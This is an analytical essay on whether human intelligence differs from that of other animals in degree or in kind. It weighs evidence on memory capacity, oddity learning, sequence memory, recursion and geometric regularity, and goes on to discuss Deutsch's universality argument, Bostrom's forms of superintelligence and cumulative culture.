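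Cantlon and Piantadosi illustrate this with a computer model that looks for the shortest program that will produce a given sequence. If the program is no shorter than the sequence, the learner might as well memorise the sequence, and has found no pattern to apply to new cases. Suppose that every letter, number and instruction counts as one symbol. "Repeat a, b twice" is four symbols long, and so is the sequence abab, so the learner gains nothing by using the rule. "Repeat a, b three times" is still four symbols long, but ababab is six. In the model, rules became worthwhile only when the learner could hold more than four or five items.

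Limits on the length of a rule work in a similar way. A learner with 10 bits (binary digits) for storing a rule has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible rules, while one with 12 bits has 2¹² = 4,096, four times as many with only a fifth more memory. If a task requires a 12-bit rule, the second learner may master it quickly, but the first never will, however long it trains, because the rule doesn't fit in its memory.

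In this way, an increase in amount could produce a new kind of ability. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Rethinking What Makes Human Intelligence Unique*, Cantlon agrees with Darwin that humans differ psychologically from other primates in degree, but adds that these differences lead to differences in kind.

Learning can also build on itself. A 12-bit rule takes only 9 bits to write if the learner already knows a 6-bit part of it and can call up that part with a 3-bit label. Words are labels like this. Someone who knows "aunt" doesn't have to think "sister of a parent" each time. Cantlon and Piantadosi cite an estimate that people take in about 2,000 bits of information about word meanings every day from birth to adulthood. A mind that can store more labels can learn longer rules, which it can then label too.

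The same arithmetic weakens the claim that some rules are permanently out of reach. With the label, the rule fits into 10 bits, so even the first learner can acquire it. Similarly, chimpanzees that had learned tokens for "same" and "different" found it easier than other chimpanzees to match one pair of objects with another pair that had the same relation. Cantlon and Piantadosi accept that symbols help any species, and think that humans gain more from them because they can store more of them. But this means that two learners with equal memories may differ in the rules they can learn because only one of them knows the right labels.

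### What the mathematics proves

Cantlon and Piantadosi also rely on theorems about computers with limited memory. One shows that if a machine's memory grows more slowly than log(log(n)), where n is the length of the input, the machine can recognise only the simplest class of patterns, which a machine with a fixed amount of memory could also recognise. This threshold is low, at just 4 for an input of 65,536 symbols (with logarithms to base 2). Another theorem shows that machines with more memory, relative to the size of the input, can solve more problems. By contrast, giving a Turing machine (the standard abstract model of a computer) a second tape to write on does not let it solve anything new.

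The theorems are correct, but they are about memory that can grow without limit as the input gets longer, and no brain has that. Strictly speaking, humans and chimpanzees both have fixed memories, so they belong to the same class.

A small difference in memory can look like a difference in kind, depending on the task. Suppose the task is to check whether a row of a's is followed by the same number of b's. A learner with a 3-bit counter can count up to 7 a's, and one with a 4-bit counter can count up to 15. If every row has 10 a's, the second learner always succeeds and the first always fails. If every row has 5, both succeed. The theory therefore needs evidence that the tasks only humans master require holding more in memory than other primates can.

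Researchers gave a bonobo and a child similar experience of language and compared them over nine months, when the child was about two years old and the bonobo about eight. The child's average utterance grew from 1.91 to 3.19 morphemes (words or meaningful parts of words), while the bonobo's stayed at 1.15. The bonobo understood more than he could produce, and could tell "Put some water in the coke" from "Put some coke in the water". But he had trouble with sentences like "Give the peas and the sweet potatoes to Kelly", which Cantlon and Piantadosi attribute to the number of things he had to keep in mind. Because the study compared only one animal with one child, it is hard to rule out a more specific difficulty with joining two nouns.

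Experiments on adults provide better evidence of causation. When people have to remember something else while solving analogies, they tend to match objects that look alike instead of objects with the same role. The added memory task is roughly an intervention in Woodward's sense. It uses up part of a person's memory and changes how they reason, even though they still know what an analogy is. These experiments show that people need spare capacity to reason about relations, but they can't show that extra capacity would be enough to make a chimpanzee reason as people do.

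### Learning to pick the odd one out

In an oddity test, an animal sees three wooden objects, two of them alike, and finds food if it tips over the odd one. Cantlon and Piantadosi report how many trials different learners needed to reach 90 per cent accuracy.

| Learners | Trials |
|---|---|
| Children aged 6 | 96 |
| Children aged 3 to 5 | 203 |
| Chimpanzees | 2,208 |
| Monkeys | 3,508 |
| Cats and raccoons | Still at chance after 4,800 |

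Cantlon and Piantadosi attribute the differences to general learning speed, because evolution can hardly have given any species a special talent for wooden blocks. The order of the species fits their theory. But the animal experiment used only three animals of each species, and the monkeys' and chimpanzees' results overlapped. The children's figures come from a separate experiment.

The counts also depend heavily on the procedure. In *Oddity learning in the squirrel monkey*, Noble and Thomas trained four squirrel monkeys, three of which reached the pass mark on a fairly complex oddity problem in a median of 800 trials. That is far fewer than the chimpanzees in the table needed, although the problem and the pass mark were different. Thomas and Frost (1983) describe results from a harder task, in which the objects differ in several ways, such as colour and size, and the animal has to ignore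 some of these differences. Apes took 530 to 640 trials and monkeys 940 to 2,060, so both groups needed fewer trials than in the simpler test. Apes learned faster than monkeys in both the simpler and the harder test, so this ranking is more reliable than the trial counts.

A failure after 4,800 trials doesn't prove that cats can't learn the rule either. Pigeons have much smaller brains than cats, yet Noble and Thomas (1985) credit a 1984 experiment with the first clear demonstration that pigeons can use the idea of oddity. Bailey and Thomas (1998) report doubts about all such results in animals other than primates. If the pigeons did learn the rule, either the training made the difference, as it did for Colombo and Scarf's pigeons in the matching task, or something other than limited capacity caused the cats to fail.

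Instruction seriously confounds the comparison with children. In *Children's Performance on “Animal Tests” of Oddity*, Overman, Bachevalier and colleagues (1996) gave children and adults the test without words, using a procedure designed for monkeys. Children up to the age of six did worse than those of about seven or eight, who did as well as adults. When the experimenters later explained the task to children who had struggled with it, the children mastered it quickly, though the explanation can't have enlarged their memories. Capacity may be the reason a child can follow an explanation and a chimpanzee can't, but comparing instructed children with uninstructed animals doesn't measure capacity alone.

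Experience also makes a large difference. *Role of Reinforcement in Discrimination Learning Set in Monkeys* (Medin, 1972) reviews research that began when Harry Harlow gave monkeys 344 problems in a row. Each problem had a new pair of objects, one of which always hid food. At first the monkeys chose correctly on the second trial only 52 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. By the end, they needed little more than one trial to solve a new problem. A practised monkey therefore learns far faster than a beginner with the same kind of brain. A child of four has already had years of practice with games and puzzles.

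These "learning sets" also give some support to the theory. Apes acquire them faster than Old World monkeys, which do better than lemurs and their relatives, so species seem to differ in how much they gain from the same practice.

The contrast is sharper when the experimenter reverses a problem, so that food is now under the object that used to have none. An animal that has learned only "choose the cylinder" has to unlearn it and start again, while one that has learned "switch when the food stops" loses only a trial or two. Apes learn both the original problems and the reversals quickly, while lemurs are quick only on the original problems. Cantlon and Piantadosi interpret this as a case of more learning capacity leading to a different way of solving the task. But the results would look much the same if apes could form rules and lemurs couldn't, so somebody would have to measure capacity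 in another way to decide between the two accounts.

### Remembering pictures

Tests of picture memory measure capacity more directly. In *Capacity and limits of associative memory in pigeons*, Cook, Levison and colleagues (2005) trained two pigeons to give one of two responses to each of many pictures. The correct response to a picture was arbitrary, so the birds had to memorise every one. The researchers then corrected for guessing. For example, a bird that gets 75 per cent of 1,600 pictures right probably knows half of them and guesses the rest, so it remembers about 800. They estimated that the pigeons remembered about 830 pictures on average, and the birds retained them for months.

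This estimate did not change over the last six months of testing, although both birds kept learning new pictures. The limit is therefore unlikely to be due to inexperience, which makes it better evidence of capacity than a count of trials.

Fagot and Cook's *Evidence for large long-term memory capacities in baboons and pigeons* (2006) compared the two species on such a task. The pigeons reached a limit at 800 to 1,200 pictures. The baboons learned at least 3,500 to 5,000 in three to five years and, according to Live Science's *Bird Brains Actually Brilliant*, had still not reached a limit when the study ended.

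The figures for people are less comparable. Cantlon and Piantadosi cite an experiment in which people learned more than 2,500 pictures in five hours, and an estimate that humans have 50 times the memory capacity of baboons. But the people only had to recognise which of two pictures they had seen, whereas the animals had to remember an arbitrary response to each picture. The baboons also had not reached their limit, so nobody knows how far it falls below the human limit.

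Memory size and learning speed may also be separate things. In Cook and Fagot (2009), in *First trial rewards promote 1-trial learning and prolonged memory*|

Both species learned hundreds of pairs of pictures and responses after a single exposure to each picture. A pigeon can therefore learn a new picture after seeing it once, even though its memory fills up after about a thousand. Cantlon and Piantadosi's definition combines storage and speed in one quantity, but an animal could be strong in one and weak in the other.

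### Remembering sequences

If capacity is what limits other species, they should manage short sequences and fail as the sequences get longer. Some results fit this prediction. When baboons and people had to touch a series of places in order, baboons were consistently better than chance at sequences of three or four places, and people at sequences of up to six. Chimpanzees that had practised for a year remembered the positions of five briefly flashed numerals about as well as people did. With six numerals, the chimpanzees were right 65 per cent of the time and people 80 per cent.

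*A test of memory for stimulus sequences in great apes* (2023), however, reports that five people learned to tell one sequence from others almost immediately, with 79 per cent correct after about 22 trials. Bonobos did not remember the sequences with any precision, and their memory for single arbitrary stimuli faded quickly, as it does in other mammals and birds. The results support the hypothesis that other animals don't store the order of what they perceive and keep only a loose collection of traces. That would be a difference in kind. A theory of gradual increase would suggest that apes fall between monkeys and humans, but on this test they did not.

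*Sequences and animal intelligence*, a 2025 review, separates the sequences an animal perceives from the sequences of actions it performs, and considers whether an animal must remember the first kind to learn the second. It may not need to, because the result of each action can prompt the next. A chimpanzee that has picked up a stone and sees a nut in front of it needn't remember the previous steps. If animals can learn actions this way, poor memory for sequences would limit tool use less than Cantlon and Piantadosi suppose.

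### Brain size and self-control

Absolute size is the simplest brain measure, but it ranks elephants above humans, because an elephant's brain is about three times as heavy. Brain size relative to body size corrects this but ranks some shrews above humans. Even so, mammals and birds with large brains for their bodies survive better when people introduce them to new environments, and absolute size predicted performance better than relative size in the largest experiment on self-control.

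In that experiment, MacLean and colleagues gave 567 animals from 36 species two tasks. One was the test in which food is moved to a new place. New Caledonian crows, in a later study, did well on it only after practice. In the other task, animals first learned to take food from the open end of an opaque cylinder, then had to do the same with a transparent one without bumping into the wall in front of the food. Species with larger brains made fewer errors, and the size of a species' social groups made little difference.

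*The comparative science of "self-control"* casts doubt on whether the results reveal much about the evolution of self-control. Going round a transparent wall only requires an animal to suppress a useless movement, while self-control in the stricter sense means giving up a small reward now for a larger one later. Parrots are among the best animals at waiting for a larger reward, yet they did poorly on the cylinder task, and *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* (2017) considers whether poor motor self-regulation or a flaw in the task explains their results.

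A 2025 reanalysis, *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals*, found that brain size predicted inhibition only among anthropoids (monkeys, apes and humans). The relationship was not significant among other mammals. Anthropoids were also the only group that did better than chance when the food moved. If that is right, a larger brain doesn't improve control in every mammal, and anthropoid brains may have something the others lack. Cantlon and Piantadosi think the opposite, because some species with large brains and a relatively small prefrontal cortex also show good control. The reanalysis included only three bird species in this test, so it provides little evidence about birds.

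### Crows and the number of neurons

*Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* (2016) reports that these three corvids, members of the crow family, did as well as great apes on the cylinder task, with far smaller brains. Chappell (2016), in *Bird brains*, notes that absolute brain size did predict performance among the birds. So size may matter within a group of similar brains and be nearly useless for comparing a bird with an ape. Even among birds, some cases do not fit this pattern easily, such as the small songbird with high self-control in *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* (2018).

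Cantlon and Piantadosi answer that neurons matter more than size. They report that the number of neurons in the cortex predicts self-control and judgements of quantity across species, and they attribute the corvids' success to neural densities similar to those of primates. But a raven's brain is so much smaller than a chimpanzee's that it would have far fewer neurons even at the same density. The raven should then do worse than the chimpanzee if performance depends on the number of neurons, and about as well if it depends on density.

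Density might matter in its own right, since signals have less far to travel between closely packed neurons, and the definition of capacity includes speed. Or the cylinder task may be too easy to reveal the ape's advantage. But researchers testing the theory have to choose between number and density before looking at the results. Otherwise they can attribute a clever species' intelligence to the number of its neurons if its brain is large and to their density if its brain is small.

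### Measuring capacity separately

Cantlon and Piantadosi concede that capacity is hard to measure directly. One method times people as they choose between several responses. Suppose someone takes 0.40 seconds to press the right key when there are two keys, 0.55 seconds with four and 0.70 seconds with eight. Doubling the number of keys adds one bit to the choice and 0.15 seconds to the response, so this person processes about 6.7 bits a second.

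Memory tests are harder to interpret because people recode what they have to remember. Someone who recognises 1, 9, 1, 4, 1, 9, 1, 8 as the dates of the First World War doesn't need to store eight separate digits, so a person who knows more history will seem to have more capacity. If the experimenter can't tell how a person or an ape has recoded the material, the score reflects both capacity and knowledge.

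Studies of children partly solve this problem, because researchers can measure capacity with one task and try to predict performance on another. In one study of children aged 3 to 5, the ability to combine several relations explained 80 per cent of the age-related variance in success on false-belief tasks. A typical relational question is whether a red stick is longer than a green one, given that red is longer than blue and blue is longer than green. In a false-belief task, the child has to predict where someone will look for an object that has moved in their absence. The tasks have little content in common, so the result suggests that the same capacity limits performance on both. But vocabulary and much else also improve between 3 and 5, and these changes could explain the gains on both tasks.

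Nobody has yet reconciled the sizes of these differences. Cantlon and Piantadosi write that evolution doubled human information capacity. Elsewhere they report that monkeys' memories fade three times as fast as humans', and that humans can remember 50 times as much as baboons. Young children learned the oddity rule in about an eleventh of the trials that chimpanzees needed. A doubling could affect each task differently, but without a formula connecting capacity to performance, we can't tell which of these figures the theory predicts.

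The capacity explanation should at least rule out some results. A species with less capacity should not learn a rule that a species with more capacity cannot learn from the same training. Two species with equal memory and learning speed should not differ greatly in reasoning or communication. No species should fail completely at the shortest version of a task if it can hold that many items in memory. Bonobos' poor memory for sequences may be a counterexample to the third prediction. Pigeons' success at learning oddity where cats fail may be a counterexample to the first, though the two species were trained differently.

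Cantlon and Piantadosi could reply that capacity varies with the material, since they allow that social interactions and the use of objects may make different demands on it. That is plausible, but each such exception makes the proposed increase less general and brings the theory closer to the account of separate abilities it was meant to replace. A stricter test would use one of their own suggestions. An experimenter could measure how well each species learns to predict the next item in a novel pattern, use the result to estimate the longest rule that species can hold, and then train all the species on rules of different lengths in an unrelated task. If the theory is right, two species should do about equally well on rules that both can hold, and differ once the rules exceed the estimated limit of one of them.

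## New kinds of representation and the argument from universality

Many psychologists doubt that more memory alone would make a chimpanzee reason like a person. They think humans represent the world in a way that other animals cannot, just as Arabic numerals allow a method of multiplication that does not work with Roman ones. Several have proposed single-adaptation theories, which trace human intelligence to one special ability.

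### Relations between relations

Even preschool children understand that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its kennel, although neither the animals nor their homes look alike. Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin's mistake*, argue that only humans can compare relations like this. In their view, other animals perceive relations, such as one object being larger than another, but do not represent the roles that things play in them. For example, "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" involve the same people in different roles. A mind that does not represent roles cannot work out which part of one situation corresponds to which part of another.

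Animals do pass some tests that seem to require comparing relations. In one, the animal sees two identical objects and has to choose another identical pair. If the two objects differ, it has to choose another pair that differ. Penn and colleagues think an animal can pass by matching how varied the displays look. If so, the test should be harder with two objects than with sixteen. Entropy, a standard measure of variety, is 0 bits for any number of identical objects. It is 4 bits for sixteen different objects but only 1 bit for two, which is harder to tell from 0.

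Joël Fagot and his colleagues gave two baboons and two people a test of this kind with 16 icons in each display. Both species learned it and could do it with new icons. When the experimenters cut the sample to two icons, the people did about as well as before. The baboons still succeeded when the two icons were the same but fell to chance when the icons were different, as one would expect if the baboons were judging how varied the display was.

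Apes can pass with only two objects. Penn and colleagues accept this but think it shows only that apes are more sensitive to variety than baboons. They argue that animals have no general idea of sameness, and cite an experiment with baboons. The baboons had learned to judge whether two objects looked the same and to sort objects into food and non-food, but they needed another 14,576 trials on average before they could reliably judge whether two objects belonged to the same category. A chimpanzee called Sarah seemed to solve analogies, such as padlock is to key as tin is to tin opener, but nobody has repeated the result. In later tests with shapes, she only counted how many features changed, so she treated a change of colour and shape as equivalent to a change of size and shading.

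The psychologist Irene Pepperberg disagrees, and holds that animals' problem-solving abilities form a continuum with those of humans. Her grey parrot, Alex, is a difficult case for Penn and colleagues. When she showed him two objects and asked what was the same or what was different, he could answer with the word for colour, shape or material. A general impression of variety would not be enough for him to choose the right word.

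Penn and colleagues could reply that Alex could see the colours and shapes. But they could say something similar about almost any success with visible objects, so their theory needs a test that an animal could pass. They describe one. Chimpanzees watched an experimenter hide a miniature drink can in a scale model, then looked for the real can in the full-sized space. Six of the seven did better than chance when each hiding place looked different, but only two did when position was the only clue. The four positions never changed, so even those two may have memorised which place in the model matched which real place. If a chimpanzee still succeeded when the hiding places moved before every trial, that would be much better evidence against the theory.

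### Recursion

Recursion means applying a rule to its own results. A speaker can put one sentence inside another, as in "The cat the dog chased ran", and then put a third inside that. To understand this example, a listener has to remember the cat while connecting the dog with "chased", and then connect the cat with "ran". In 2002 Marc Hauser, Noam Chomsky and Tecumseh Fitch proposed that recursion is unique to humans and at the core of language.

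Many earlier animal experiments did not test for this. They used patterns such as two items of type A followed by two of type B, which an animal can recognise by counting. *Recursive sequence generation in monkeys, children, U.S. adults, and native Amazonians* (Ferrigno, Cheyette and colleagues, 2020) used pictures of brackets that had to close in the right order. The learners practised touching the pictures in two orders, A B b a and A C c a, where a capital letter stands for an opening bracket and the small letter for its partner. The experimenters then showed them B, b, C and c together for the first time and rewarded any order.

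A learner that has understood the nesting should produce B C c b or C B b c. One that remembers only positions knows that B and C come early and b and c come late, so it should produce crossed orders such as B C b c just as often as nested ones. One that has learned which item follows which should produce B b C c, because b came straight after B in training.

| Group | Nested orders, as a share of all responses | Nested orders, as a share of nested and crossed |
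|---|---|---|
| American adults | 93% | 93% |
| Tsimane' adults (Bolivian Amazon) | 63% | 74% |
| American children aged 3 to 5 | 43% | 72% |
| Macaques, first test | 26% | 48% |
| Macaques, after two more lists | 25% | 72% |

The three macaques at first seemed to remember only positions, although they did better than the children on the practised lists. After more training, two of them preferred nested to crossed orders about as strongly as the children did. But the macaques made fewer crossed orders without increasing their overall share of nested ones, and the third macaque mostly produced B b C c. In a test with completely new brackets, only one macaque clearly preferred the nested order. This is good evidence that a monkey can learn to nest one pair inside another, but it doesn't show that monkeys in general find nesting natural, as children seem to.

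*Recursive sequence generation in crows* (Liao, Brecht and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with crows, which did as well as the children and better than the macaques. Smithsonian Magazine reports that Chomsky was not convinced, and that the psychologist Arnaud Rey thought the birds might simply have learned to link each bracket to the next. Liao told Scientific American that birds that knew only that opening brackets come first would have produced as many crossed orders as nested ones, and the crows did not. Her answer rules out memory for positions alone, but it is less effective against a mixture of the two simpler strategies, in which a bird starts with an opening bracket, links the inner pair, and leaves the remaining closing bracket until last. The test with new brackets was meant to exclude this mixture in macaques.

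The macaques' test had only one level of nesting, though the crows went on to produce deeper nesting with longer lists. The theory is about an ability to nest without limit, but people also have trouble beyond two levels. Cantlon and Piantadosi, who attribute the human advantage to greater information capacity, give the example "The senator the chef the mouse saw attacked laughed". People's trouble with such sentences looks more like a shortage of memory than the lack of a rule. Among the children in Ferrigno's experiment, those who could repeat longer lists of digits also nested more often, but memory explained only 17 per cent of the variance. The macaques also made more slips than the children, and Ferrigno and colleagues estimate that without such slips the gap between them would shrink by about 40 per cent.

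### Mental programs

In *Symbols and mental programs*, Dehaene, Al Roumi and colleagues extend the idea of recursion beyond language. They propose that humans compress what they see and hear into short programs made of symbols, and that other primates cannot. For example, someone who watches a dot zigzag through the eight corners of an octagon can remember "move to the next corner, then reflect, four times" instead of eight separate places. Adults and children made mistakes on more than half of the irregular sequences, but did much better when the dot traced zigzags, squares or rectangles. The length of the shortest program for each sequence predicted how hard it was to remember.

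Monkeys could not remember eight places, so the comparison used four. People found the four places much easier to remember when they were next to one another around the circle, but monkeys did not. This is better evidence for a difference in kind than the monkeys' failure with eight places, because they could remember four places and still did not benefit from the pattern.

Dehaene's team also showed people and baboons six four-sided shapes, one of which had a corner out of place. People found the odd shape much faster among squares and rectangles than among irregular shapes, presumably because "four equal sides and four right angles" is a short description. Preschoolers and Himba adults in Namibia with little or no schooling showed the same effect. The twenty baboons did not, even after extensive training. An artificial neural network that recognises images without such descriptions predicted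 the baboons' errors well. A list of geometric properties predicted educated adults' errors well, and young children and the Himba fell in between.

Two crows did show the effect. Schmidbauer, Hahn and Nieder report in *Crows recognize geometric regularity* (2025) that one bird found the odd shape in 48 per cent of its first 60 trials with four-sided shapes and the other in 57 per cent, when guessing would give 17 per cent. Both did better with more regular shapes from the start, so they had not learned this during the test. Mathias Sablé-Meyer, who worked on the baboon study, said in NHPR's *A crow's math skills include geometry* (2025) that baboons are much closer to humans than crows are, and that his team had trained the baboons much more.

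The crows had an easier test. Their odd shapes had a corner moved by 75 per cent of the average distance between corners, compared with 33 per cent for the baboons, and the crows had to do well in five sessions in a row before moving on. Baboons might also notice regularity under these conditions. The result also doesn't show that crows use programs, since a purely visual process might produce the effect when the differences are that large. An experimenter could test this by checking whether the neural network that predicted the baboons' errors also predicts the crows' errors.

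### Memory for sequences

Magnus Enquist, Stefano Ghirlanda and Johan Lind locate the difference earlier, in how animals store what they perceive. *Memory for stimulus sequences* (Ghirlanda, Lind and Enquist, 2017) collects 108 experiments on 14 species of birds and mammals. The animals regularly confused a red light followed by a green one with green followed by red, or with two green lights. Some still made these errors after thousands of trials.

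The explanation proposed in *Sequence representation as an early step in the evolution of language* is that animals don't store order. Each stimulus leaves a memory trace that fades, and the animal responds to how strong the traces are. Suppose each trace starts at 1 and halves whenever another light appears. The sequence red, green, green leaves a red trace of 0.25 and a total green trace of 1.5, while green, red, green leaves 0.5 and 1.25. An animal could learn to tell these apart, but only slowly and with many errors. Someone who has stored "red came first" can tell them apart immediately.

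The bonobos' poor memory for sequences is the main evidence for this theory in apes. But Reindl and colleagues (2025) found in *Humans may not have a uniquely enhanced sequence memory* that both people and chimpanzees did better when the order of events made causal sense. One chimpanzee succeeded after 324 trials. Lind, Wartel and colleagues (2025) reply in *Results from Reindl et al. (2025) support rather than challenge the sequence hypothesis* that their theory predicts this. They have a point, since the theory allows that animals can learn to tell two sequences apart, but holds that they do so without an accurate record of the order. One chimpanzee's slow success is therefore compatible with both views. A chimpanzee that learned one sequence slowly and then recognised new ones almost at once would be much harder for the theory to explain.

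Another possibility is that animals and humans use the same mechanism with different settings. In a brain that joins stimuli into larger units, or chunks, one such setting is how often two things must occur together before they are stored as one. *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning of learning* considers whether differences in this setting could explain the gap. Storing more chunks takes more memory, and the number of possible sequences grows very quickly with their length. Ten possible stimuli give a thousand sequences of three and a million of six. On this view, only a brain with a lot of spare memory could keep track of order so precisely, and the difference between animals and humans would be one of degree.

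### Macphail's language device

Macphail argued that all non-human vertebrates may be equally intelligent, and made an exception only for humans. His 1987 article *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence*, which shares its title with the later collection, attributes human superiority to a language-acquisition device, an inborn mechanism for learning language. In his account, other vertebrates solve problems mainly by forming associations, which help them detect what causes what. Humans do this too, but they can also put what they know into sentences.

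Attempts to teach language to apes are the most direct test. According to Cantlon and Piantadosi, apes with more than four years of language training still produce only about 1.6 words at a time, while three-year-old children produce three or four. This fits Macphail's theory, but apes also have trouble remembering individual words, which a missing device for grammar would not explain.

The neurologist Oliver Sacks described a rare case of a human growing up without language, a deaf boy called Joseph who had learned neither speech nor sign by the age of 11. Scientific American's *The Emergence of Intelligence* quotes Sacks's observation that Joseph could sort and recognise things but seemed unable to plan or consider anything hypothetical. Joseph had presumably inherited whatever mechanism humans have for learning language, so the mechanism alone was not enough to give him these abilities.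 But he had also missed years of conversation and teaching, which could account for much of the difference between him and other children.

Dehaene and colleagues point out that adults who lose the use of grammar through brain damage can still do algebra. The brain regions active when people follow geometric sequences also overlap little with the classical language areas. So people may need language to acquire some ways of thinking but not to use them later.

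### Testing for a difference in kind

A sudden jump in performance does not by itself show a difference in kind, because a little extra memory can also turn failure into success, as it did for the learner with the larger counter. An experimenter can separate the two explanations by changing the length of the task. If only capacity differs, both species should pass the shortest versions, and the weaker one should fail as the task gets longer. If one species lacks the right kind of representation, it should do badly even when there is almost nothing to remember.

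The baboons' test with shapes comes close to this because all six shapes stayed in view, so the baboons' indifference to squares is hard to attribute to poor memory. But the crows' success counts against the claim that only humans notice geometric regularity. Cantlon and Piantadosi can explain that success by crows' densely packed neurons, although a density similar to that of primates would not by itself explain why the baboons failed. The crows' test was easier, which might explain the difference.

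Evolution may also have taken smaller steps than the gap between living species suggests. Suddendorf (2008) attributes the apparent break between humans and other animals to the extinction of all our close relatives. In a class whose pupils all scored below 20 or above 90, scores would appear to jump even if ability varied smoothly in the wider population. *Homo erectus* drew parallel lines and zigzags on a shell in Java about 540,000 years ago, which suggests that at least one extinct relative had some of the sense of geometry that living apes seem to lack. Even if evolution crossed the gap in small steps, through intermediate species that are now extinct, chimpanzees and humans might still differ in kind today.

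More training should fix a failure that comes from slow learning, but not one that comes from lacking the necessary representation. By this test, macaques' difficulty with nesting looks like a difference of degree, while baboons' indifference to squares looks more like a difference of kind. The test is not decisive. An animal that succeeds after thousands of trials may have found another way to solve the problem, so experimenters check whether it also succeeds with new materials. An animal that fails may need different training rather than more. Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, notes that nobody knows which early experiences lead children to think about relations, and suggests that animals given the same experiences might do better.

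A single-adaptation theory also has to show that the ability it proposes accounts for human advantages elsewhere. Macphail's article describes how to look for a shared mechanism. If one species does worse on some problems but equally well on others, the problems it finds harder probably depend on a mechanism that the others don't. If it does worse on every problem but eventually solves them all, the difference is more likely to lie in processes common to nearly all problems. Humans learn faster than other primates even on simple tasks, which favours a general advantage. But the baboons could learn to pick out an odd flower or patch of colour, yet did no better when shapes were regular, which suggests a more specific advantage.

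The theories disagree about how much the human abilities share. *The Emergence of Intelligence* proposes that a single facility for putting things in order serves language, planning, music and throwing. It cites stroke patients with language problems who also have difficulty with unfamiliar sequences of hand movements. But the strokes may have damaged two separate, neighbouring regions. Dehaene and colleagues think that humans have several separate systems for language, music and mathematics, all of which combine symbols recursively. That would explain why a patient can lose grammar and keep algebra, but a single evolutionary change would then have to have altered several brain circuits at once. The most useful experiment would be to improve one ability and measure the others. Tokens for "same" and "different" helped chimpanzees to compare relations, but nobody has shown that teaching an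 animal any one of these abilities produces the rest.

### The argument from universality

If humans can think in ways that chimpanzees cannot, some other mind might be able to think in ways that humans cannot. The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that this is impossible. His argument starts from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that one computing machine could imitate any other, given a description of that machine and enough time and memory. Computer scientists call such a machine universal. A laptop, for example, needs only a different program to play chess, edit photographs or predict the weather.

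Deutsch's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A universal computer can simulate any physical process as accurately as one likes, including whatever happens in a brain.
2. So anything that a more intelligent mind does, a universal computer could do with the right program.
3. A human with enough paper, or a computer to help, can carry out any program.
4. Humans can also create explanations by guessing and then criticising their guesses, and there is no limit to what a mind that works in this way can explain.
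5. So minds that can create explanations differ only in speed, memory and knowledge. None of them can understand something that another could never understand.

He calls such minds universal explainers. Chimpanzees are not among them, so by his argument there is one great difference in kind, between minds that can create explanations and minds that cannot, and no further difference in kind among the minds that can.

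Most physicists and computer scientists accept the first premise, although the mathematician Roger Penrose rejects it for human understanding. The third premise is true if time and paper are unlimited. But a person can carry out a program without understanding what it does. Someone could work through Stockfish's instructions by hand and make excellent chess moves without learning why they were good. Similarly, a person could in principle carry out every step of a superior mind's thinking about physics and understand physics no better than before.

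The argument therefore depends on the fourth premise, which does not follow from Turing's result. A laptop is universal in Turing's sense, but it cannot explain anything without the right program. Deutsch defends the premise by arguing that humans have already understood things far outside what they evolved to deal with, such as the interiors of stars, and that any fixed limit on what we can explain would be arbitrary. This makes the premise plausible but does not prove it, because having explained many things does not show that humans could explain everything.

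### Speed, quality and running time

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence combines many smaller minds into a system that far outperforms any existing one. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in ways that speed alone doesn't explain, much as humans are smarter than chimpanzees. On Deutsch's view, humans could understand the ideas of any quality superintelligence, given enough time.

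The two views conflict less than they seem to. Bostrom accepts that each form of superintelligence could eventually build the others and so achieve whatever they can. He thinks the three forms differ in what they can do directly, without first building something better. Deutsch's argument is about what a mind could eventually understand, even if it took a billion years.

Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory problems require, shows how much this leaves out. Suppose a host has to seat 100 guests at two large tables, and some pairs refuse to share a table. One program tries every possible arrangement. There are 2¹⁰⁰ of these, so at a billion a second it could need about 40 trillion years. Another program seats one guest, puts everyone who refuses to sit with that guest at the other table, and then does the same for each guest it has just seated.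 When it has no more refusals to follow, it starts again with a guest who hasn't been seated. There are only 4,950 pairs to check, so it finishes in a fraction of a second. Both programs find a seating plan if one exists, and both can run on the same laptop.

Faster hardware hardly helps the first program, because each extra guest doubles the number of arrangements. A computer twice as fast can seat only one more guest in the same time. A different design can also save time without making anything new computable. For example, a Turing machine with a second tape can check whether a text of a million letters reads the same backwards in about 3 million steps, while the obvious method with one tape takes hundreds of billions.

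Deutsch could say that the second seating program contains more knowledge, and that anyone could learn its method. He would be right, but if "knowledge" includes methods of reasoning and learning, his conclusion rules out very few explanations of why one mind is more intelligent than another. A mind that compares relations, compresses shapes into programs or stores the order of events would also differ from others in its knowledge. In the seating example, the gap exists because one program follows the refusals and the other ignores them until it has seated everyone.

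If its premises are true, the argument from universality establishes that humans with unlimited time and memory could eventually understand any explanation, which would be an important limit on how different minds can be. But it doesn't explain why one student understands a proof in an afternoon and another needs a month, because both are universal explainers. It also doesn't identify what chimpanzees would need to become universal explainers. Deutsch himself says that nobody yet knows how human creativity works, so "humans can create explanations and chimpanzees cannot" describes the difference without explaining what produces it.

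## Culture and accumulated knowledge

Most people who can write numbers or know what stars are made of learned it from somebody else. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart?*, argue that humans are cleverer than other animals mainly because we inherit tools, words and methods that hardly anyone could have invented alone, and that innate problem-solving talent matters much less. They point out that calculus, the telephone and the theory of natural selection each had more than one inventor, which suggests that the necessary ideas were already in circulation.

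Each generation learns what the last one knew, improves some of it and passes it on, a process biologists call cumulative culture. If this explains the gap in intelligence between species, a human baby might be no better than a young chimpanzee at physical problems and still far surpass it as an adult, because the baby can learn much more from others.

### How knowledge accumulates

Accurate copying matters most for complicated skills. Suppose that building a boat takes 20 steps. If learners copy each step correctly 95 per cent of the time, only 36 per cent of them will be able to build the whole boat. If they copy each step correctly 99 per cent of the time, 82 per cent will. *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture* (Lewis and Laland, 2012) supports the same idea with a more general model.

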